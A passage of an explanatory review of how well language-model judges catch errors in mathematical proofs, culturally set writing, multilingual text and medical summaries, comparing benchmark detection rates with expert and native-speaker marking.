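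Judges in the study gave a score first and explained it afterwards, so their comments may not reflect how they reached the score. Having to answer with a bare number may also have made them worse at finding errors. The researchers looked at some runs in which judges could write an analysis before scoring. These judges often identified serious flaws but still gave generous scores, though the study doesn't report an exact frequency.

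Another problem, in abstract algebra, asked for a proof of a false statement. One model's proof relied on the false claim that the polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain. If they did, all the polynomials with no constant term would be multiples of one polynomial that also has no constant term. That polynomial would have to divide both x and y, but only non-zero constants do. The expert gave this proof 0. Nearly all the judges gave 0.9 to attempts at proving the statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro described one as "mathematically sound and well-structured".

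A judge can also penalize good work when a problem asks for a proof of a false statement. In a problem about networks, half of the statement to be proved was false, and one model answered with a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that the counterexample was valid but scored the answer 0.75 because the problem had asked for a proof.

GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem and an error message. These submissions deserved 0, but neither mark is a pass, so the marking errors don't contribute to the 38.0%.

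### Differences between fields

Judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. The scores Llama gave there averaged 0.36 above the experts', and those from Qwen 2.5 Max averaged 0.30 above. Across all ten fields, Llama's average was 0.901 and the experts' was 0.795, an inflation of 0.106. Inflation was 0.083 for Qwen and 0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were among the judges that graded more harshly than the experts, by 0.14 and 0.15 respectively. The researchers suggest that experts in this field accept proofs that omit standard steps, while the models deduct marks for the gaps.

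Greater score inflation in combinatorics doesn't show that judges are worse at spotting errors there, though they may be. A lenient judge would inflate scores more in combinatorics anyway because more of the proofs were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems but all of those on ordinary differential equations. If a judge catches half of the flawed proofs in every field, it wrongly passes 5% of all proofs in a field where 10% are flawed and 35% in a field where 70% are flawed.

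The figures for individual fields also seem to be based on few problems. The study's pass rates for combinatorics are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests there may have been only 11 combinatorics problems, or 55 proofs.

### Formatting and stricter rubrics

Mathematicians usually write proofs in LaTeX, a typesetting language with commands for symbols and equations. *QEDBENCH* tested whether judges gave higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, which look more mathematical. The correlation between LaTeX density and score was 0.169 for Qwen and 0.157 for Llama. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero.

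These effects are small. A correlation of 0.169 means that density accounts for about 3% of the variation in Qwen's scores. The calculation also didn't control for proof quality, so some of the correlation could arise because denser proofs were better. That seems less likely because GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores were closest to the experts', didn't show this pattern on the same proofs. Formatting may have slightly affected the two most lenient judges, but it can't explain most of the errors they missed.

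The team also gave the judges a stricter rubric, which penalised advanced theorems a student on the course wouldn't be expected to use without proof. These are the results for all seven judges.

| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 65.6% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.9% | 16.1% | 77.9% |
| Grok 4 | 60.6% | 10.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.9% | 7.7% | 81.7% |
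| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 40.5% | 6.3% | 76.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.9% | 3.4% | 74.9% |

The stricter rubric raised GPT-5.2 Pro's detection rate by 3.6 percentage points and its false alarm rate by about 2 points. DeepSeek-V3's detection rate rose by 4.5 points and its false alarm rate by 3.8. So the judges became slightly harsher but not much better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

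The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that more detailed instructions are unlikely to fix LLM judges. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the experts marked only with the original rubric. A judge that followed the stricter rubric perfectly would reject some proofs for using advanced theorems, and these rejections would count as false alarms if the experts had passed the proofs. The stricter rubric also mainly restricted which theorems a proof could use, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would perform if a rubric described the particular errors that models tend to make.

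The models again differed much more in detecting flawed proofs than in overall agreement with the experts. Gemini 3 Pro caught more than twice as many flawed proofs as Llama, but its agreement was only 7 percentage points higher. A grader that passed every proof would have had 67.7% agreement.

### Harder proofs and newer judges

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training labelled the proofs. The models being tested saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. Each model judged every proof four times, and the figures are averages.

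| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs detected | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 52 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 49 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 47 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 43 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 34 points |
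| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 34 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 32 points |

The label "xhigh" refers to GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, its results were almost the same.

The judges differ greatly in how strict they are. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a sound proof but missed 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed only 27% of the flawed proofs but rejected 21% of the sound ones. GPT-5.2 caught many more flawed proofs than Claude, but it also rejected a third of the sound ones, which made it slightly worse than Claude at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

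These rates come from proofs selected to be difficult to judge, so they don't describe typical proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, which removed proofs that were obviously right or wrong. This selection makes VerifierBench a useful test of difficult cases, but a judge would probably catch a larger share of the errors in an unselected set.

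In *FaithSieve* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged proofs written by GPT-4o and correctly classified 88% of the olympiad proofs and 87% of the university proofs as right or wrong. When it also had to locate the first error, it got 72% and 75% completely right. GPT-4o is a much older model, so its errors may be more obvious than those of recent models. These overall accuracies also don't show how many flawed proofs GPT-5.4 missed.

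### Fatal and recoverable errors

Some benchmarks record only the first error in a solution. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to keep reading past it, because a model's proof may contain a recoverable error before a fatal one. A fatal error breaks the whole argument. A recoverable error is a local fault that a small correction would fix, such as a slip in notation.

One proof in the set contains both. The problem is to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof starts with a curve that has the shortest perimeter. It uses a standard method for finding the best curve under a constraint to show that this curve must bend by the same amount everywhere, so it must be a circle. The proof concludes that the circle is the shortest curve.

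In step 5, the proof defines a direction pointing to the right of the curve but uses a formula for one pointing to the left. This changes a sign, but the curve still bends equally everywhere, so the error is recoverable.

The fatal error is in step 9. The proof establishes only that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle. It never shows that one exists. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number. If N is the largest positive whole number, then N² can't be greater than N, so N must be 1. Each deduction is valid, but there is no largest whole number. The conclusion about the circle happens to be true, which makes the gap easier to overlook.

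VerifierBench counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors, even recoverable ones. If a judge notices a wrong sign but passes the proof because it considers the error harmless, the benchmark counts this as missing a flawed proof. Kong and colleagues don't report how many proofs contain only recoverable errors.

Their breakdown of GPT-5.5-xhigh's mistakes suggests that this matters. In one set of verdicts, it passed 112 flawed proofs:

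| Error that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed | Number of proofs |
|---|---|
| A conclusion without enough justification | 51 |
| A wrong calculation | 15 |
| A missing case or an unfinished argument | 14 |
| A reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 |
| A misreading of the problem | 11 |
| Other errors | 10 |

A reference to the wrong earlier step is often trivial, but the largest group of faults consists of claims that the proof needed to justify and didn't. GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 sound proofs. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by objecting to a skipped routine step. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to be in telling an acceptable shortcut from a real gap.

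Experts also disagree when marking proofs. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked models' answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, so some pairs agreed only moderately. In Kong and colleagues' study, the experts saw language models' verdicts while marking. They were told not to trust these verdicts, but the verdicts may still have influenced some labels.

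*GTBench* also shows that a judge can look more accurate when the proofs are good. GPT-4o passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs, and the experts passed 81%. It passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, and the experts passed 12%. These gaps are imprecise because there were only 11 problems, so each proof accounts for 9 percentage points. Close agreement on GPT-5's proofs is also weak evidence of good judging, because there were few errors to miss.

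### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

To check whether judges rejected flawed proofs for the right reasons, Kong and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compare each judge's explanation with the experts' notes. Its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. Taking the explanations into account lowered every judge's detection score.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
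| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The lower scores are averages that include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of flawed proofs that a judge rejected for the right reason. A rejection gets 1 point if the explanation covers all the relevant errors, and 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few false complaints. It still gets 0.5 if it misses the fatal error.

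GPT-5.5-xhigh earned an average of about 0.75 points per rejection (55.1 / 73.3). It could have reached this average by finding the main error nearly every time, or by explaining half of its rejections perfectly and the other half poorly. It could therefore have rejected anywhere from about 37% to 73% of the flawed proofs for broadly the right reason.

### Proving and checking are different skills

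Kong and colleagues used 31 doctoral-exam problems to test whether the model that writes the best proofs is a good choice of judge. The models wrote their own proofs and judged 91 existing proofs of the same problems. An automatic verifier that the team had trained on expert marks graded the models' own proofs.

Better provers tended to be better at rejecting flawed proofs. The rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78, where 1 means the models came in the same order on both. But better provers tended to accept fewer sound proofs, with a correlation of −0.49. These tendencies largely cancelled out, and proving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with overall performance as a judge. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best prover, with a score of 62%, but it accepted only 53% of the sound proofs. GLM-5.2 scored 36% as a prover and was the best judge overall.

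These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 11 entries, two of which are the same model at different settings. Strictness may also explain part of the pattern, since a model that rejects more proofs of every kind will catch more errors but also reject more sound proofs. Still, the results on the full set of 888 proofs are similar. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59% of the undergraduate problems and GLM-5.2 proved 44.5%, but GLM-5.2 was clearly better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

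This is consistent with the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that judges do badly on questions they can't answer. Being able to solve a problem probably helps a judge, but the judge also has to follow someone else's argument, find the weak step and decide how much that step matters.

### Models released since

The newest judges in *QEDBENCH* are GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. VerifierBench includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers have since released stronger models, but there is little evidence on how many flawed proofs these catch.

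Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent papers to GPT-5.6 Sol. They passed the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unsolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and a new instance of the same model reviewed each one. The reviewers approved 80% to 85% of the solutions from the first two rounds and all 17 from GPT-6 Astra Pro. No experts checked the solutions, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra Pro made no errors or its reviewer missed some.

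Nie and colleagues found more direct evidence of missed errors when they applied their own checking method to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Every preprint contained mistakes, and OpenAI's internal models had missed all the ones they found. This shows that some of the most capable models can miss errors when they check mathematics, though it doesn't give a detection rate, and a mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily invalidate its main result.

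A small check of GPT-5.5 was more encouraging. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 judged each proof three times and accepted it if at least two verdicts were favourable. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. But even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were flawed, ten chosen at random would all be correct about 6% of the time. The check also didn't measure what share of flawed proofs GPT-5.5 rejected, because the researcher read only accepted ones.

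*TCSAlgBench* reports that the checker in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a similar benchmark, agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs. The checker used a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, but had a correct proof to compare against, which a judge of new mathematics wouldn't have.

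## Native speakers' marking of cultural errors

A story set in Bangladesh is harder to check from the page alone than a proof, because the reader may need to know what people there drink, where they meet and which smells remind them of funerals. To measure how many cultural errors LLM judges miss, researchers therefore have to ask local readers to find the errors first. The most detailed evidence comes from *JuICE* (2026), a test by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google, and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. No judge they tested found more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had marked.

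### Thin and thick errors

Some cultural errors are simple factual mistakes. One response in the test mentions an undergraduate degree in environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada, which offers no such degree. This is a thin error because anyone could find it by checking the university's list of courses.

A thick error may contain no false statement. One story puts a character in a coffee shop in Bangladesh, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell. Jasmine does smell pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies, and in Javanese culture a sudden strong scent of it can suggest that a spirit is present.

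Some errors could be classed as either kind. An answer about Korean desserts claimed that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Korean annotators marked this as unnatural because they knew of no such desserts. The researchers classed it as a thick error, a clash between elements that are each real, but it could also count as a false claim about what bakeries sell.

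The terms "thin description" and "thick description" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records only that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant, which might be a flirtation, a secret signal or a parody of someone else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied the idea to the study of cultures.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI testing in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. In their workshops, 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka discussed AI-generated images of their own cultures. Checking whether an image showed Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly took little cultural knowledge, but some objections took much more. For example, one Pakistani participant rejected an image of women wearing jewellery at a press club, because women go there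 to protest and these looked as if they were at a picnic.

Participants often struggled to explain what was wrong with an image, and some said only that "there's a vibe". This makes it hard to write a rubric for an LLM judge, because a rubric can include only what its author can put into words. The workshops used images and had few participants, so they are better evidence of what local viewers notice than of how often AI makes cultural errors.

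### How the researchers collected the errors

*JuICE* covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B, wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice of up to 400 words about everyday matters such as food, holidays and school. They wrote about all four countries in English, and also about South Korea in Korean, Indonesia in Indonesian and Bangladesh in Bengali. Each of these seven combinations of country and language had 150 responses, for a total of 1,050. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small language slips wouldn't dominate the results.

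The marking had two rounds:

1. Two native speakers independently read each response, highlighted any words that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. In total, 44 people took part. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 marked the same responses in the same way.
2. The native speakers checked the marks. If a person had made a mark, the other annotator for that response checked it. If a model had made it, both annotators did. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed.

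Gemini 3.1 Pro then tidied the explanations, adjusted the boundaries of the highlighted passages, merged duplicates and sorted the errors into categories. The final set has 7,470 marked passages, or about seven per response.

### Matching a judge's mark to a person's

In the main test, a judge read each response paragraph by paragraph and listed the passages it considered wrong. Two readers who notice the same error will often highlight slightly different words, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when two marks match. They used

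overlap = number of words in both passages / number of words in either passage

and counted a match if the overlap was more than 0.2. For example, annotators marked the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". A judge that marked only "harbinger of peace" would have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33, which counts. A judge that marked only "jasmine" would have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, which doesn't. Nor could a judge succeed by highlighting everything, because a 60-word passage that included the phrase would have an overlap of only 9/60, or 0.15.

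The researchers chose 0.2 because it agreed best with a language model that compared the reasons for the two marks, with an average F1 of 0.79. The rule itself ignores the reasons, so a judge that objected to the grammar of the jasmine sentence would get credit for finding the cultural error.

### What the judges found

The table shows how six of the judges performed against all 7,470 errors.

| Judge | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
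|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 55% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 34% | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 0.35 |

These figures may favour Gemini and GPT, because earlier versions of both helped to find the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also set the final boundaries of the passages it later had to match. The researchers therefore calculated separate detection rates for the errors that people had marked. The highest rates were 48% for Gemini 3 Flash and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

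Detection also depended on the kind of error. The ranges below cover the six judges with the highest F1 scores, measured on the full set.

| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language slip (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact (thin) | Mentioning a degree that the university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope (thick) | Treating "religious activities" in Indonesia as if they were all Islamic | 28–47% |
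| Wrong connotation (thick) | Presenting the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
| Missing context (thick) | Leaving Catholicism and Confucianism out of a list of Indonesia's minority religions | 19–31% |

The format of the test may partly explain the poor results on missing context. Annotators can't highlight missing text, so they have to attach the complaint to some nearby passage, and a judge has to choose the same one. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that marking passages is a poor way to record omissions.

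A second test avoided some of this difficulty by asking judges only whether a given sentence contained an error. Missing context was still the hardest category, with detection rates of 10–31%. Doddapaneni and colleagues, who used scores for whole answers, also found that GPT-4 Turbo missed removed facts much more often than reversed ones. Judges are therefore probably worse at noticing omissions, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

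Accuracy was again high despite poor detection, because about 82% of the sentences contained no error. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly but caught only 24% of those with errors.

The gap between thin and thick errors was smaller across a wider set of judges. In each of the seven settings, the average detection rate of 14 models was between 3 and 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones. Some of these models were weak and missed most errors of every kind, which limited how large the gap could be.

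### Checking the facts

Retrieved facts can help a judge grade short factual answers, so the researchers tested whether retrieval would also expose cultural errors. A language model extracted the cultural claims that each sentence implied. Given a sentence about a girl who hurried downstairs to eat the paratha and lentil soup her mother had made, it extracted the claims that both foods are common breakfasts in Bangladesh and that houses there often have more than one storey. The model then looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia or Google results, and the researchers counted any sentence with an unsupported claim as an error.

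| Evidence | Claims without support | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73% | 17% | 24% | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 20% | 20% | 9% | 0.12 |

Checking claims against Wikipedia rejected many true ones, because Wikipedia has no entry for many ordinary details of daily life. Google Search supported far more claims, but it also supported claims in 2,122 sentences where annotators had marked an error. For example, one response mentioned *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief. The search confirmed that *han* exists and roughly what it means, but the response described it as a feeling about funerals, when Koreans use the word for a much broader, historical sorrow.

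The detection rates are low partly because the fact-checker looked only at cultural claims, while the errors it had to find included language slips. This doesn't explain its low precision, though. The *han* example also shows a limit of the method, since confirming that a cultural concept exists doesn't show that a writer has used it properly.

An even simpler check did little to separate good responses from bad ones. For 210 responses, the researchers had a cultural norm from an existing database that each response was supposed to reflect. A judge decided that 98 did, but these still averaged 6.1 marked errors each, compared with 8.6 in the others. The claim about black garlic passed this check because the database recorded that Koreans often eat sweet garlic bread.

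### Telling judges what to look for

The researchers also gave judges definitions and examples of the error categories. This raised Gemma 4 31B's detection rate from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%, so its F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation across different wordings of the same prompt, which was about 0.02.

Detection improved slightly more for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). The choice of examples seems to matter, because using only examples of thin errors lowered detection in four of the five thick categories. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the guidance raised detection of thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points, but precision fell enough that both models' F1 scores dropped slightly. The researchers ran each of these prompts only once.

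Guidance therefore changes which errors a judge looks for, but it can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. For example, a definition of "wrong connotation" doesn't include what jasmine means in Java.

### How well would a person do?

It is hard to judge whether an F1 of 0.51 is poor without knowing what a native speaker would score, which the researchers didn't measure directly. The closest figure they give is how often a second annotator agreed with an error that the first had marked.

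| Setting | Thick share of the errors people found | People's marks that a second person accepted | Gemini 3 Pro's marks that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 70% | 64% | 84% |
| South Korea, Korean | 48% | 79% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 45% | 72% | 88% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 36% | 87% | 91% |

People agreed with each other least in the United States, where the largest share of errors was thick, and most on Bengali responses, where the share was smallest. Four settings are too few to prove a link, but it makes sense that readers would disagree more about connotation than about spelling.

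The second annotator also had an easier task than the judges did. This annotator saw the marked passage with an explanation and only had to accept or reject the complaint, whereas the judges had to find errors without help. These figures therefore measure how often people accept each other's complaints, not how many errors a second person would have found alone.

People accepted the models' marks more often than each other's. In the seven settings, they accepted 84–93% of marks from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared with 64–87% of marks from people. These rates suggest that the 46% precision of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an underestimate. In the main test, a judge's mark counted as wrong whenever it matched nothing in the existing set, even if it pointed to a real error that nobody had marked. But annotators may have been too willing to accept a model's confident explanation, so the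 true precision could be well above 46% but still below 84%.

People also missed many errors. They marked an average of 2.3 errors per response in the first round, of which at most about 1.7 were kept after checking, while the final set has about 7.1 per response. On average, then, one native speaker working alone found no more than a quarter of the errors in the final set. Marks from two models make up much of that set, which makes the comparison unfair to people but also shows that models catch some cultural errors that people miss.

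People and models seem to notice different errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. But Gemini marked about twice as many errors per response as people, so it may have marked just as many thick errors. A developer who relied only on people or only on models would miss many errors that the other would have caught.

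Kasner and colleagues found that marking errors is difficult for people even when culture isn't involved. They had crowdworkers and models mark errors in short texts, such as weather forecasts, that language models had written from data. The crowdworkers had all passed a qualifying test. In a sample the researchers checked, 45% of the crowdworkers' marks and 48% of the models' marks were fully correct. Those models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The result mainly shows the risk of treating one person's marks as the truth, which *JuICE* reduces with a second round of checking.

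### When people from the same culture disagree

A second checker can't settle every case, because people who share a culture disagree about what represents it. In Qadri and colleagues' workshops, some Pakistani participants objected that images of women in traditional clothes made the country look backward. Another replied that the images should represent the culture as a whole rather than a small minority of women. Participants also learned things about their own country. One from Skardu, in the north, described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, while another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

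Qadri and colleagues conclude that such judgements have no single correct answer, and that evaluators should discuss their disagreements. *JuICE* instead discarded every error on which the checkers disagreed. This makes the remaining errors more trustworthy, but it probably removed many of the subtler thick errors. Judges still missed most of the thick errors that remained, even though these should have been among the clearest. Discarding errors also meant that a judge would have lost precision for flagging one of them, even though at least one local reader had noticed it too.

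Some of the remaining errors are debatable too. Annotators objected to a character holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar, because Koreans usually drink beer with fried chicken during big football matches. They acknowledged in their explanation that someone might drink soda there. A judge that passed this sentence may have made a reasonable decision, and it is unclear how many other errors are this debatable.

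The annotators were also a narrow group. The researchers recruited them mainly through universities and the survey site Prolific. In South Korea, eight of the ten were under 25 and nine were women. In Bangladesh, ten of the 14 were under 25 and 13 were men. An older woman in a Bangladeshi village would probably notice some errors that these annotators missed and accept some details that they rejected.

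The category assigned to each error is less certain than the error itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choice of category agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, and people agreed with each other at only 0.59. The detection rates for similar categories, such as wrong scope and wrong connotation, are therefore too imprecise to rank reliably. Disagreement over categories is less likely to explain the larger difference in detection rates between language slips and missing context.

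### Weakness in a language and weakness in a culture

A judge might miss an error in a Bengali story because it reads Bengali poorly or because it knows too little about life in Bangladesh. The scores for individual countries don't separate these causes well. Averaged over 14 models, F1 was lowest for English responses about the United States, at 0.21, and highest for Bengali responses about Bangladesh, at 0.42. The difference doesn't show that the models know Bengali and Bangladesh better, because the Bengali responses contained more than twice as many errors, and more of them were language slips, which are easier to find. Even the best judge reached only 0.34 on the American responses, so reading a language well is not enough to catch the errors.

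On average, the models caught a larger share of thick errors in English responses than in local-language ones, by 7 percentage points for Indonesia and 5 for Bangladesh. For thin errors, English had a 3-point advantage for Indonesia, and there was almost no difference for Bangladesh. A weaker grasp of the local language may therefore make cultural errors harder to notice. However, the English and local-language responses contained different errors, so some of the gap could come from differences in their difficulty.

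Training a model for a region didn't clearly help either. On Indonesian responses, Qwen-SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asia, had an F1 of 0.263. Qwen3 30B, a general model of similar size, had 0.260, and GPT-5.5 had 0.465.

Most other multilingual studies test language but not culture. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) mechanically damaged texts in four languages by cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences. A judge then compared each damaged text with the original, and preferred the original 84% of the time in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, the judge gave the same verdict on only 48% of pairs when the two texts swapped places.

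The evidence is thin, since KC tested one small, compressed model, Qwen2.5 7B, on ten original texts per language. KC also reports a 23-point gap between Hindi and Swahili on a combined reliability score, but the scores are 0.714 and 0.550, so Swahili is 16 points, or 23%, lower. Still, noticing that half of a text is missing takes no knowledge of East Africa, so the drop in Swahili suggests that the model is weak in the language itself.

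Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), used parallel texts to test whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Across 25 languages, the average Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of verdicts, was only about 0.3. Consistency was worst in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. When a judge gives different verdicts on equivalent texts, at least one must be wrong, but kappa doesn't show which.

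Judges can also give distorted scores in low-resource languages. *MM-Eval* (2024), an early benchmark for multilingual judges, found that they often gave middling scores in these languages, which makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues) shows that a judge can choose well between two answers and still score some languages systematically higher than others. Suppose a judge gives equally good texts an average of 8 in English and 7 in Swahili, and a developer keeps only those that score at least 7.5. The developer would throw away most of the good Swahili texts, even if the judge always picked the better of two.

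Researchers often don't check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language. Sometimes that language was English, where a check is least needed. One team built a judge to grade dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. In three of the papers with no such check, the judges graded text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

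The review also argues that researchers should test linguistic and cultural competence separately, because a judge may have one without the other. It cites Watts and colleagues (2024), who found that LLM judges agreed less with people when directly scoring answers in Bengali and Odia, and also on answers that involved cultural nuance. A judge could therefore do well on a test of Bengali grammar and meaning and still not flag the coffee shop as odd.

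## Evidence from medicine, law and scientific review

Many doctors, lawyers and scientists check other people's writing as part of their work, so researchers can compare LLM judges with professionals in these fields. But the human checkers in these studies range from official examiners to students, which affects how reliable each result is.

### How healthcare studies check their judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and found 134 studies that used LLM judges on healthcare tasks. Seven date from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The judges graded diagnoses, summaries of patient records, answers to medical questions and advice to patients, among other things.

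The review collects three measures of how well the judges agreed with human experts.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At most 36 of the 134 studies supplied these figures, and fewer if some appear in more than one row, so the medians describe a minority of the studies. Others may have checked their judges with different measures, such as F1. The medians may also be too favourable, since researchers whose judge disagreed with clinicians have less reason to publish results that depend on it.

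Agreement was higher when the judge had a narrow question and something to check against. In one study, a judge compared 13,290 statements from hospital narratives with patient records and agreed with experts on 89% of them. In another, where judges rated mental health counselling, agreement was 73%.

None of the three measures is a detection rate, and they can be high for reasons other than the judge's accuracy. One judge agreed with people on 80% of items but had a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. Another agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

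The review also reports that Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked unaltered medical concepts, but only 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered. Kappa depends partly on how common each verdict is, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that a judge validated on mostly sound material could do much worse on the faulty items it is supposed to catch.

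### Fluent summaries and shared mistakes

Clinical summaries are especially worrying because a doctor may read the summary instead of the full record. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study of whether software could check such summaries without experts. According to Li and colleagues, the study's LLM judges were unreliable at detecting made-up facts. On some qualities, the judges' scores tracked the experts' scores less closely than BERTScore did, even though BERTScore only measures how similar two texts are.

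*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports much more positive results. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored clinical summaries using a questionnaire that researchers had already validated with human raters. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.818, comparable to the reliability of expert raters. The judge took 22 seconds per evaluation on average, compared with 600 for people.

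The two findings can both be true, because a judge's overall scores can match a doctor's even if the judge misses an occasional invented allergy. A hospital would need to know how often the judge catches such errors before relying on it to screen individual summaries.

The healthcare review describes some judges that rewarded fluent writing despite factual mistakes, or treated a confident tone as a sign of professional credibility. Others seemed better at medical language than at medicine. In a study of software that assigns diagnosis codes to patient records, the judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled past illnesses, which made the software look better than it was. For example, a judge that treats a past illness as current will accept a code that should have counted as wrong.

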